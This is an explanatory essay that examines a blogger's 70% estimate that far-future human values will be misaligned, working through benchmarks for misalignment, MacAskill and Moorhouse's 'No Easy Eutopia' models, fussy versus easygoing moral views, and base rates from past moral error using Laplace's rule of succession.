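# How likely it is that far-future values will be misaligned, and how to form such a probability

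## A 70 percent estimate and the ideas needed to judge it

Moral philosophers ask what would make a society's values right or wrong, while forecasters ask how values change and how far ahead anyone can predict the changes. Many of the people who ask both questions about humanity's values in the far future, thousands of years from now or more, are longtermists. They hold that the effects of present choices on the distant future matter a great deal morally, since nearly all the people and other minds that will ever exist may be still to come.

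In July 2025, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated how likely we are to have bad values in the far future. His essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He put the chance that those values will be at least slightly misaligned at "maybe 70%". Misaligned here roughly means that whoever is in charge cares about the wrong things or leaves somebody out. He worried less about a permanent dictatorship than about a civilisation with mostly decent values and a few mistakes that make the future far worse than it needed to be.

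One such mistake would be to neglect digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers instead of brains. If such minds are possible, they could be easy to copy and could come to vastly outnumber biological creatures, so a society that treated them as mere tools might cause suffering on a huge scale without noticing. Another would be to carry wild nature, which many people love, to other planets. If the typical wild animal's life holds more misery than pleasure, spreading ecosystems spreads misery. The error he considers most likely to be serious is leaving most of the reachable universe empty, which a civilisation might do if it shared the common view that there is no strong moral reason to create additional happy lives. He thinks this would lose most of the value the future could have had, though many philosophers would consider it a perfectly acceptable choice.

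He gives four arguments for expecting misalignment. Nearly every past society held values that now look badly wrong, so it would be surprising if our successors held none. Nobody has identified a mechanism that would reliably eliminate moral mistakes. People are deeply attached to wild nature, and that attachment may well last until they can spread wild nature elsewhere. And because nobody can observe consciousness from the outside, people may never be certain which beings can suffer, so they could keep ignoring some of them.

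He sets two arguments against these. The first is that very advanced AI could improve moral reasoning so much that people find the moral truth or, if there is none, learn what they would value after ideal reflection. The second is that the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society thinks matter, has grown from the tribe to roughly all of humanity, so it may keep growing until it includes every conscious creature.

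These six arguments are not independent evidence. By his own account, the track record counts for little if the moral circle will keep expanding, and the complaint about a missing mechanism mostly stops applying if AI-assisted reflection works. The 70% is an overall judgment, since he offers guesses for some of the parts but never combines them into the total.

He nevertheless calls the future good *in expectation*, meaning that the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, is positive. His reason is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, while many people want things to go well for those they care about. A powerful civilisation with flawed values would therefore tend to produce less good than it could have, but would seldom set out to cause harm.

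As an invented example, suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and has a 30% chance, while a slightly misaligned future is worth 10 and has a 70% chance. The expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, which is positive but far below 100. It would be negative only if the misaligned futures were worth less than about −43 on average. Whether they could be that bad depends a good deal on how people treat digital minds. He concedes that the future is likely to be bad if people neglect them, because nearly all minds will be digital. Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher who works on the moral circle, had already taken a gloomier view in *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk* (2018), that the far future does not look very good in expectation and has a significant chance of being very bad. Anthis describes the views behind this as mostly intuitions, so the disagreement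 is between two people's judgment calls.

### What the number is for

People who want to help the far future have to choose between making it more likely that there is one and making it better if there is. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. He proposes instead to improve the futures in which humanity survives, because those could still fall far short of what is possible. The choice affects careers and donations. According to the EA Forum's *Moral circle expansion*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had by 2022 listed promoting positive values as a possible top priority.

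The estimate bears on this choice because the expected value of the future is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that humanity survives and *q* is the average share of the best feasible value that a surviving civilisation achieves. This counts extinction as zero. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.37 (from the figures above), eliminating extinction risk would add 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037. Perfecting humanity's values would add 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.567, about fifteen times as much.

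But if the probability of misalignment stays at 70% and a slightly misaligned future is worth 95 instead of 10, *q* rises to 0.965. Abolishing extinction risk then adds about 0.097 and perfecting values only about 0.032, so the priorities flip. We can conclude very little from the probability of *some* misalignment without also estimating how much value a misaligned future loses.

Bentham's Bulldog has since said that he thinks the loss is enormous. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he compares a world optimised according to the right values, a world optimised for a compromise among reasonable moral views, and a world that nobody steers by any particular moral view. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and that the unsteered world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, an unsteered future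 would have less than 1% of the achievable value. A few weeks later, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, he wrote that he expects more future value to be lost through moral errors than through extinction. That follows from the small fractions, but the fractions are guesses, and they depend on moral assumptions that many people reject.

According to Anthis, the strongest objection to working on values is that, however large the potential gain, social change may be harder to advance than technical research on AI. A related objection is that any effect we have on values today will fade over the centuries, so only survival makes a permanent difference. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, responds that a lock-in might happen this century, after which values and institutions would stay fixed for a very long time. If so, people's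 values at that moment would matter far more than their values in an ordinary century.

### What it means to say 70%

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Bentham's Bulldog's credence in misalignment is 0.7. One way to interpret such a number is through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

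Suppose a weather forecaster works in a town where it has rained on 40% of October days. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of comparable past cases, and she uses it as her starting estimate. One October morning she sees a front coming in from the west, so she raises her estimate to 70%.

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, that doesn't refute her forecast, because she allowed a 30% chance of that. To judge her, we need many forecasts. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she says 70%, and her other forecasts, such as 20% and 90%, match the outcomes in the same way. Calibration is a minimum standard. If it rains on about 40% of October days, a colleague who forecasts 40% every day in October will also be well calibrated over a typical run of years, but his forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an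 umbrella.

Very little of this carries over to the far future. There is only one far future, and it will arrive long after the forecaster and his critics have died. We also can't use the usual remedy of checking his record on similar questions, because no forecast of people's values thousands of years ahead has ever been old enough to check. A base rate is easier to find because there are many past societies to count, but it is unclear whether they are comparable to a civilisation with digital minds and vastly better technology.

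Another difficulty is that people disagree about what would make the forecast come true, whereas anyone can check a weather forecast by looking outside. Suppose a future galaxy is full of minds whose lives are only just worth living. On *totalism*, the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, this could be close to the best possible outcome. On *critical-level* theories, adding a happy life does good only if its welfare is above some threshold, so the same galaxy could be worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog uses these two theories to show how much depends on unsettled moral questions. Two observers who knew all the facts about that galaxy could still disagree about whether his 70% forecast had come true.

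We also can't rely on the people alive at the time to score the forecast. A society that has stopped counting some class of minds as morally important will conclude that its values turned out fine, and so will score the forecast wrongly. We can criticize the forecast now for weak evidence or for inconsistency with its author's other beliefs, but we can't check it against the outcome.

### Whether future values can be studied at all

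The philosopher John Danaher thinks the future of values deserves systematic study despite problems like these. He calls this study "axiological futurism", axiology being the theory of what is good and bad. In *Axiological Futurism*, he points out that people who think about the future tend to expect enormous technological change while assuming, without support from history, that values will stay roughly the same. Even someone who believes in timeless moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of those truths has changed over time. The study is useful whatever you think of present morality, since you may want to get ahead of the correction if it is mistaken and will want to protect it if it is right.

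Danaher considers the objection that studying future values is hopeless speculation. He replies that the aim is to map the range of values that civilisations might come to hold and to plan for several scenarios, without making precise forecasts. He also considers the worry that we are too caught up in our own morality to imagine another, and answers that historians and anthropologists manage to describe moral outlooks they do not share. He grants that a picture of future values could help to bring those values about, or provoke people into preventing them, and he regards this as a problem for every study of the future. These are decent defences of the field, but they do little to support a figure like 70%, because assigning probabilities to the possibilities is more ambitious than mapping them.

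In *Predicting what future people value*, Jim Buhler rejects both parts of the more specific challenge that future values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict, leaving nothing to study. He thinks it quite unlikely that our descendants will share our values, because values have changed throughout history and we have no reason to think our own moment is special. The exception he takes most seriously is a sudden lock-in of values caused by advanced AI in the next few decades. He also mentions the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to recognise how much they have changed while expecting to change very little from now on.

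As for predictability, he says researchers have already made significant progress. When a reader asked what progress he meant, he pointed to work by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how competition, such as a race to settle space, might replace compassionate values with ones that spread faster. He credited them with identifying important considerations, not with making successful predictions. Later in the same discussion, he said he had become more sympathetic to some version of the position he had set out to criticise.

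His case that values will change is the stronger half of his argument, but it doesn't show that they will get worse. Someone in 1700 who predicted that people would come to reject slavery would have been predicting a large change in values for the better.

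## What "misaligned values" means and how the definition moves the probability

The person in 1700 who foresaw the rejection of slavery was predicting an improvement by our standards, but by the standards of 1700 he was predicting that people's values would go wrong. So before anyone can put 70% on the claim that far-future values will be misaligned, they have to say which benchmark they mean, whose values they are talking about, whether they are assuming that humanity survives, and how large a departure counts. Two people who agree about everything that will happen can still give very different probabilities if they answer these questions differently.

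An invented society helps show how much the answers matter. Ten thousand years from now, humans live on several hundred planets. They are healthy, free and kind to one another, and none of them is poor. Trillions of digital minds do most of the work. Humans own these minds, run them when they are useful and delete them when they are not, and hardly anyone wonders what this is like for the minds. In this example, the digital minds are conscious and many of them suffer. We can call this the kind society, because its human members would describe it that way.

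### Which benchmark

The kind society does fairly well when judged by *present values*. It has achieved most of what people now say they want for humanity, and few people today believe that anyone can wrong a computer program. But this benchmark counts moral improvement as misalignment. If values keep changing, far-future values will almost certainly differ from ours, and a civilisation could avoid misalignment only by keeping its morality roughly as it is now. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists this as one of the ways to fail, because a society that preserved the typical values of the early twenty-first century could miss out on much moral progress.

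*Idealised values* are what people would value if they had full information and reflected long and carefully. The kind society's current values probably differ from its idealised ones, because its members have never looked hard at whether their software suffers. If they found that it did, many would presumably want to change things. But some might still conclude, after long reflection, that humans come first. The result could depend on where they started or on the order in which they heard the arguments. There would then be several sets of idealised values, and the society's current values might match only some of them.

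In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper worry about this benchmark. He argues that nobody can spend their whole life trying to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, because at some point people have to decide who to be. If he is right, part of the benchmark doesn't exist until someone makes that choice, and even complete information about the kind society wouldn't settle whether it had departed from the benchmark.

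The remaining option is *moral truth*. If suffering is bad wherever it occurs, the kind society is badly misaligned, however long its members have reflected. But a moral realist can't assume that the truth favours digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a future in which digital beings receive full voting rights, multiply faster than humans and soon control most of society. If human values are distinctively important, that future might lose almost everything worthwhile.

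Anti-realists believe there is no moral truth for values to depart from, so they need another benchmark for misalignment. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". This works, but the benchmark can then vary from person to person. Two anti-realists whose reflection would lead them to different values are estimating the probabilities of different events, so they could give 40% and 90% without disagreeing. The essay that gave the 70% figure argues that realists and anti-realists should reach much the same conclusions. That is reasonable if ideal reflection would lead most people to similar values, but this convergence is an extra assumption.

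It is also easy to switch between benchmarks without noticing. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, proposed simply asking what humans want, and thought the answer was roughly that all sentient beings get to do what they want. Given how people treat farm animals, that is much more plausible as a guess about humans' idealised values than as a description of their present ones.

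A single probability of misalignment can hide a mixture of benchmarks. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.5 in moral realism and 0.5 in anti-realism. She thinks the chance of misalignment is 80% if there is a moral truth, and 60% if the standard is her own idealised values. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, but she doesn't think any single event has a 70% chance of happening.

### Whose values, and in which futures

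Suppose that nine out of ten humans in the kind society would vote to protect digital minds, but the few companies that own the computers have blocked every attempt. The average human has good values, but the owners do not. The digital minds far outnumber the humans and presumably object to suffering, so if we count them too, the average member of this society has excellent views about digital minds even though the society keeps mistreating them.

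The average of people's values is a poor guide when power is very unequal. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the extreme case, a dictator in permanent control of a stable world government. Society could then be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted, and everyone else's values would make little difference. To predict how the future will go, it makes more sense to weight people's values by how much of the future they control.

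Even then, people could treat digital minds badly without having bad moral beliefs. The people in charge might believe the right things but not care. They might have decent moral principles but wrongly think that digital minds are mere tools, perhaps because that belief is convenient, or because they trained their AI advisers to agree with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention these possibilities, and add that a political system might prevent people with the right beliefs and motives from getting their way. A strict definition of misaligned values would include only false moral beliefs, and perhaps indifference. The 70% essay uses a looser one, since its list of possible errors includes mistaking conscious beings for unconscious ones. The looser definition should get a higher probability because it covers more possible futures.

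The probability of misalignment also depends on how we count futures in which humanity dies out or loses power. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Humanity dies out in 10, and in another 10 humans live on but an AI with quite different goals holds all the power. Humans stay in charge in the remaining 80, and their values are misaligned in 52 of those. The probability of misalignment is 52/80, or 65%, if we consider only the futures that humans control. It is 62/90, or 69%, if we consider every future with living humans and count the AI's values as misaligned. It is 72% if we also treat extinction as a failure of values. MacAskill's framework would use the first figure, since he counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. All three figures come from the same forecast, and the differences between them are modest compared with the effect of changing the benchmark.

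### Small errors and large losses

The phrase "slightly misaligned" could describe how wrong the values are or how much value is lost because of them. A small error can cause a large loss. The kind society's moral code needs only one amendment, to extend to digital minds the concern it already shows to humans. Yet nearly all its inhabitants are digital, so that one omission may account for most of the suffering in the society. A large error can also be harmless. People who thought it was fine to torture unicorns would have terrible values about unicorns, but the error would cause no suffering because unicorns don't exist.

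Discounting is a good example because its effects can be calculated. Suppose a society mistakenly values each year's welfare 2% less than the previous year's. It would accept a policy that makes next year better by one unit but makes every year from two centuries on worse by half a unit, because the discounted losses total only about 0.44 units. Over a million years, the undiscounted loss is roughly 500,000 units. MacAskill gives a similar example in a footnote, with losses starting after 150 years. On his figures the discounted losses come to about 1.2 units, so the society would reject the policy, but it would accept if the losses started slightly later.

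If we measure misalignment by how much value we lose, a 2% discount rate is an enormous departure from the right values, though most people would call it small.

### Thresholds for a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure losses against a *best feasible future*, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. They set its value at 1 and the value of extinction at 0. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

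Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to place other futures on the scale. Suppose you would be equally happy with a guarantee of some future and with a gamble that gives a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The guaranteed future then has a value of 0.3 for you. This method works only for moral views that can compare any two prospects and do so consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views can't, and on such views there may be no fact about whether a future reaches 50%.

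They apply the scale to what they call *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all extremely happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. It is better than the kind society, and most people would be delighted to hear that their descendants will live there.

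Suppose we could swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The authors admit in their summary that nearly everyone's intuition is to refuse. That intuition implies that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. They think the intuition is mistaken. If it is sound, many pleasant, ordinary futures are closer to the top of the scale than the authors believe, and values that lead to such futures may not be very misaligned.

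Their 50% line has no special moral importance, and they point out that going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is as large an improvement as going from 45% to 55%. A future far below the line could still be wonderful compared with today's world.

### The product model

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, than a sum. A low score on one factor would then greatly reduce the total value, even if the other scores were high. If the kind society scores 0.95 on each of four factors and 0.02 on its treatment of digital minds, its average score is 0.76, but its value is 0.95⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.016.

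They compare this to a person who has good friends, an interesting job and severe chronic pain. Only one problem separates this person from an excellent life, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the best. That is a good reason to think the parts of a good life depend on one another. It doesn't quite justify multiplying them, because a zero for any part would make the total zero, and someone in severe pain can still get something out of seeing a friend.

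In the paper's toy model of this idea, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, so the product averages (½)ᴺ. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03, the 75th percentile is only about 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

It follows that fewer than one future in a thousand scores above 0.5. We can also work out the exact share. The probability that a product of five such factors is greater than *x* is

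1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

For *x* = 0.5, *t* is 0.693 and the bracket is 1.9985. The probability is 1 − 0.99925, or about 0.075% (roughly one future in 1,300).

This calculation treats a score of 1 as the best feasible future, though the best feasible future is defined by a percentile. If the model described every possible future, its 99.99th percentile would be about 0.64, so a mostly-great future would need to score only half of that, 0.32. About 0.6% of futures would reach that score, eight times as many as in the original calculation.

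The bigger limitation is that the factors are random, as if nobody in the future were trying to raise them. This is deliberate, because *No Easy Eutopia* asks how large the target is when no one makes a serious, coordinated effort to hit it. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that great futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people build aeroplanes because they are trying to. So 0.075% is not a forecast, which would also require an estimate of how likely people are to aim at the good.

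The toy model also can't represent futures with negative value, because it restricts its factors to positive numbers. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, calls the series one of the most important works in longtermism, but in separate comments he says this restriction is a major mistake. Humanity might fill the universe with suffering wildlife or neglected digital minds, and the result could be worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such futures are possible.

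If one of the five factors, say the treatment of digital minds, ranges from −1 to 1, half of all futures have negative value and the average falls from 0.03 to exactly 0. The share above 0.5 halves, from 0.075% to about 0.04%. Brobin's objection therefore doesn't undermine the claim that mostly-great futures are rare, but in this version of it the future is no longer good on average. Letting two factors go negative would make the model worse, since two atrocities would multiply to make something good, so a serious model of bad futures would need a different structure.

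It is also questionable to assume that the factors are independent, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about wellbeing and how to share out space. In the extreme case all five factors are equal, so the value of the future is one random number raised to the fifth power. The average rises to 1/6 and about 13% of futures exceed 0.5, over 170 times as many as when the factors are independent. The true share is presumably somewhere between these two cases, which leaves a very wide range.

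The number of factors is a guess too. The paper's summary lists thirteen matters that a future society could get wrong, from population ethics to decision theory. With thirteen factors instead of five, the average value is about 0.0001. Nobody has a principled way to count the factors, and whether two mistakes are separate or parts of the same mistake can depend on how you describe them.

The 70% essay raises a different doubt, that abundance makes bad values less harmful. Errors in values usually lead people to make bad trade-offs between good things, but with nearly limitless technology they could have plenty of each. Hardly anyone wants animals to suffer on factory farms, but people want cheap meat, and if they could have it without the farms, their indifference to animals would do less damage. If abundance guarantees at least 0.8 on each of the five factors, the average future is worth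 0.59 and the worst possible one 0.33.

This objection is strong for harms that people cause as a side effect of getting something else, but much weaker for goods that nobody thinks to create. If people see no reason to fill empty galaxies with happy lives, better technology won't make them want to, and those who are never created can't object. The essay accepts this and regards a failure to create happy lives as the most likely serious error. That failure is serious, though, only if creating those lives would have been very valuable.

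### Fussy and easygoing moral views

That depends on your moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures counts as close to the best, and *easygoing* if a wide range does. Their precise definition assumes that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures, by its standards, are very unlikely then, say less than 1% likely.

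The kind society is a failure on most views where digital suffering matters, so common-sense utopia is a better test here. An easygoing liberal, who mainly wants people to live as they choose, would call that utopia at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such liberal views are hard to defend once spelled out.

They begin with views on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, much as a few cities are far larger than the rest, so people would have to use those galaxies in the right way.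 They cite a survey about people's most intense experiences, in which over half said that the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. That is thin support for a claim about all the minds that anyone could ever build, as they seem to recognise when they call such surveys preliminary. But the size of the universe is enough to make these views fussy even without the survey evidence.

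One way to avoid this is to say that value has an upper limit, so that a good enough future gets close to the limit and extra galaxies add little. One reply is that this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may be infinite and full of other civilisations, then humanity adds only a tiny fraction of the total. Any smooth curve relating value to resources is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the value humanity adds is again proportional to the resources it uses.

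The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good things with bad things. Suppose it gives goods and bads separate limits of equal size and then adds the results. If common-sense utopia is mostly great, then one star system's worth of good things gets at least halfway to the upper limit. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad things gets at least halfway to the lower limit. If a civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources badly, it produces one star system's worth of bad things, which cancels at least half of the maximum possible good. Its future is then not mostly great, even though it is as close to perfect as any civilisation could plausibly come.

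Finally, a view could subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the limit to what is left. "No Easy Eutopia" accepts that this view is easygoing but finds it implausible. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant solar system would, on this view, turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia. The paper also argues that the view could end up favouring extinction, because it limits how good the future can be but not how bad.

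These are serious problems, but every theory about the value of huge populations has serious problems, including the ones the authors find more plausible. If total welfare is valuable without limit, we should give up common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction, which the authors say seems fanatical. Someone who finds that harder to accept than the story about the extra solar system can reasonably keep the easygoing view.

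MacAskill seems to have moved away from adding up welfare. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, he became troubled by the idea that the best future might consist of trillions of copies of the same optimised life. He now sets out a case for "saturationism", the view that additional lives stop adding value once there are enough similar ones. Scale would then matter less, but a saturated future might need an immense variety of excellent lives, so it isn't obvious that the view is easygoing.

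Most of us are unsure which of these views is right, and how we handle that uncertainty also matters. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person splits her credence equally among three views. One has no upper limit and values common-sense utopia at 0.0001. The other two have an upper limit and value it at 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great.

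"No Easy Eutopia" rejects this way of averaging because it assumes that the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the simple average, that discovery should have cut the unlimited view's weight in choices on a familiar scale to less than a billionth of what it was, merely because the view's best feasible future had become so much better. That seems absurd. The paper's preferred methods give the unlimited view more influence, so their results are fussier. The paper also says that comparisons like this are too difficult to support strong conclusions. Its case for fussiness is good enough that nobody should take an easygoing view for granted, though I would not treat it as settled.

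### Where 70% could fit

The probability of misalignment and the expected share of value can change independently. If every possible future were worth 37% of a perfect one, the chance of falling below the 50% line would be 100%. If 37% of futures were perfect and the rest worthless, the chance would be 63%, but the expected share would still be 37%.

The 70% figure is the probability that future values will fall short, with no stated threshold for how far short counts as misaligned. The five-factor model is too crude for forecasting, but it shows how strongly the probability depends on that threshold.

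| A future counts as misaligned if its value is | Share of futures that count |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 100% |
| below 0.9 | over 99.9999% |
| below 0.5 | 99.9% |
| below 0.1 | 92% |
| below 0.01 | 51% |
| below 0 | 0%, because the model excludes it |

To get 70% from this model, we would have to draw the line at about 0.026, which nobody would choose without already having 70% in mind. A model with correlated factors, or with people who aim at the good, would give different percentages. But the top row would hardly change under any realistic assumptions, because a civilisation is very unlikely to get every moral question exactly right. The bottom row could range from very low to alarmingly high, depending on how people treat digital minds.

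Taken literally, then, "at least slightly misaligned" deserves a probability much closer to 100% than to 70%. The essay seems to use a more demanding definition. It puts the chance that people will neglect digital minds below 50%, and the chance that people trying to maximise value won't dominate the future above 50%, in which case most of the possible value is probably lost. A figure of 70% fits that last claim reasonably well.

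One precise version of the claim is that, if humans keep control of their future, the people who control most resources in 10,000 years will act on values that forfeit at least half of the best feasible value, judged by what the forecaster would value after ideal reflection. A total utilitarian who doubts that anyone will aim at the good should give this claim a probability well above 70%. An easygoing liberal who expects abundance to continue could give it a probability below 20%, even if both expect exactly the same future.

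## Past moral error as a base rate

After deciding what counts as misaligned, a forecaster needs a base rate. The natural one is how often past societies held gravely wrong values, and most people today would say that they nearly always did.

### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) makes this argument about the present in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. He thinks modern Western societies, particularly America, are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it happens on a large scale, and many members of society share responsibility for it. For example, Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for slavery.

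Williams starts from the claim that nearly every past society was guilty of some moral catastrophe. He challenges readers to name one, other than ours, that avoided systematic oppression, needless war and routine torture, and doubts that they can. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise think that most people born since the invention of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe. The claim is hard to dispute for the large states that left written records, but less certain for small foraging bands, because we know much less about how they treated one another.

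The next premise is that most wrongdoers didn't realize they were doing wrong. Williams, who admits he is no historian, suspects that many crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors sincerely believed in what they were doing. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims, and that they arose from prevailing moral beliefs and not from a shortage of resources. This probably separates belief from material interest too sharply, since people easily believe what is in their interest to believe. Slaveholders made money from slavery, and Williams accepts that Southerners before the Civil War were right to say that abolition would damage their economy. If self-interest produced many of the errors, a much richer society might have less reason to repeat them.

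The Romans had abolished human sacrifice and congratulated themselves on being civilised, while they crucified people and kept slaves. They recognised the progress they had made without seeing how much more was needed, and we are in the same position. Williams points out that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If our present values are correct, his generation was the first to find them obvious. He calls it "un-Copernican" to assume that we happen to live at that privileged moment, just as it was a mistake to assume that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

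Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. Even if all your favourite political causes triumphed, your society could still be seriously harming about a million people a year, or doing something comparably bad, in a great many ways. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, abortion in America is a catastrophe on that scale. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering 100 million American pigs a year is too. Hardly anyone has considered some of the odder possibilities, such as that every human brain contains a second, subordinate mind that spends its life taking orders from the first. Someone who is 95% confident of being right on each of 15 independent questions should be only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, confident of being right on all of them. Williams thinks the true figure is lower, because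 the full list of questions is much longer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the same conclusion with a table of moral outlooks, each of which implies that today's world contains a catastrophe. On most religious views, the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. Environmentalists object to the destruction of ecosystems, and communists to capitalism and extreme inequality. The table is useful because we can conclude that something is badly wrong without knowing which outlook is right. But it leaves out people who are fairly content with the modern world, and they might be right. Some of the complaints are also more about conduct than values. For example, cosmopolitans object that millions of children die each year of easily preventable diseases. Hardly anyone thinks those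 deaths are acceptable, but we don't do enough to prevent them.

To apply this argument to the far future, we have to add the premise that later societies will probably err too. Williams doesn't assume this. He allows that the pattern may eventually end, and he expects that when a generation first gets everything right, its parents will have got nearly everything right. We don't have such parents, but people ten thousand years from now might. He also recommends sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral and scientific progress, which would make little sense if moral catastrophes were permanent. His evidence is therefore strongest for our own time and gets weaker the further ahead we look.

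### Turning the record into a number

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strongly a run of identical results should lead us to expect another. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) illustrates his method with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Two white draws were certain if both balls are white and had a probability of ¼ if only one is. If these two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now ⅘ and ⅕. The probability that a third draw is white is therefore ⅘ × 1 + ⅕ × ½, or 90%.

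For moral history, we can replace the urn with an unknown probability *p* that a society makes a grave moral error. Suppose *n* societies have existed and all of them erred. The probability that the next one errs is the average chance of *n* + 1 errors in a row divided by the average chance of *n* in a row, taken over all possible values of *p*:

∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

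This is the rule of succession, which assumes that the trials are independent and that every value of *p* was equally likely at the start (Zabell 1989). Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why it rises. The rule is meant for people who know nothing about what they are predicting except a count of past cases.

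Before any evidence, the rule gives a 50% chance that the first society will get everything right, which seems far too generous. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this 50% starting value tends to make the rule overestimate the chance of anything unprecedented, and recommends choosing a lower one using common sense or comparable cases. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does especially badly when background knowledge suggests a long wait for an event but observations cover only a short time. A society free of grave moral error would be unprecedented, and the wait for one could easily be long.

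A standard way to build in a starting chance of 1 in 10 is to change the formula to (*n* + 9)/(*n* + 10). The table shows the probability that the next society errs under both assumptions.

| How we divide up the past | Cases, all with grave errors | Starting chance of no error: 1 in 2 | Starting chance of no error: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human civilisation | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Ten eras | 10 | 92% | 95% |
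| A hundred societies | 100 | 99% | 99% |

These figures are for the next society, not the far future. Suppose we divide 5,000 years of history into 100 periods of fifty years, all with grave errors, and ask about a society 900 periods, or 45,000 years, from now. The order of the periods doesn't matter under the rule, so the 900th period has the same 99% chance of error as the next one. But the chance that *all* of the next *m* periods err is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), or about 10% here (101/1001), and it falls towards zero as *m* grows. So even after a very long run of errors, the rule assigns zero probability to errors continuing in every period forever. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes this consequence as apparently counterintuitive.

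The probability that far-future values are misaligned depends on whether a society that gets its values right keeps them right. If each period's outcome is independent of earlier ones, the probability is 99%. If moral success lasts, the far future can be misaligned only if every earlier period also fails, so the probability is 10%. We can't use history to choose between these figures because, on this way of counting, no society has ever got its values right, so we have never seen whether one would keep them.

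### Which cases to count

We can count the same past as one civilisation, ten eras or a hundred societies, and the resulting probability ranges from 67% to 99%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we choose.

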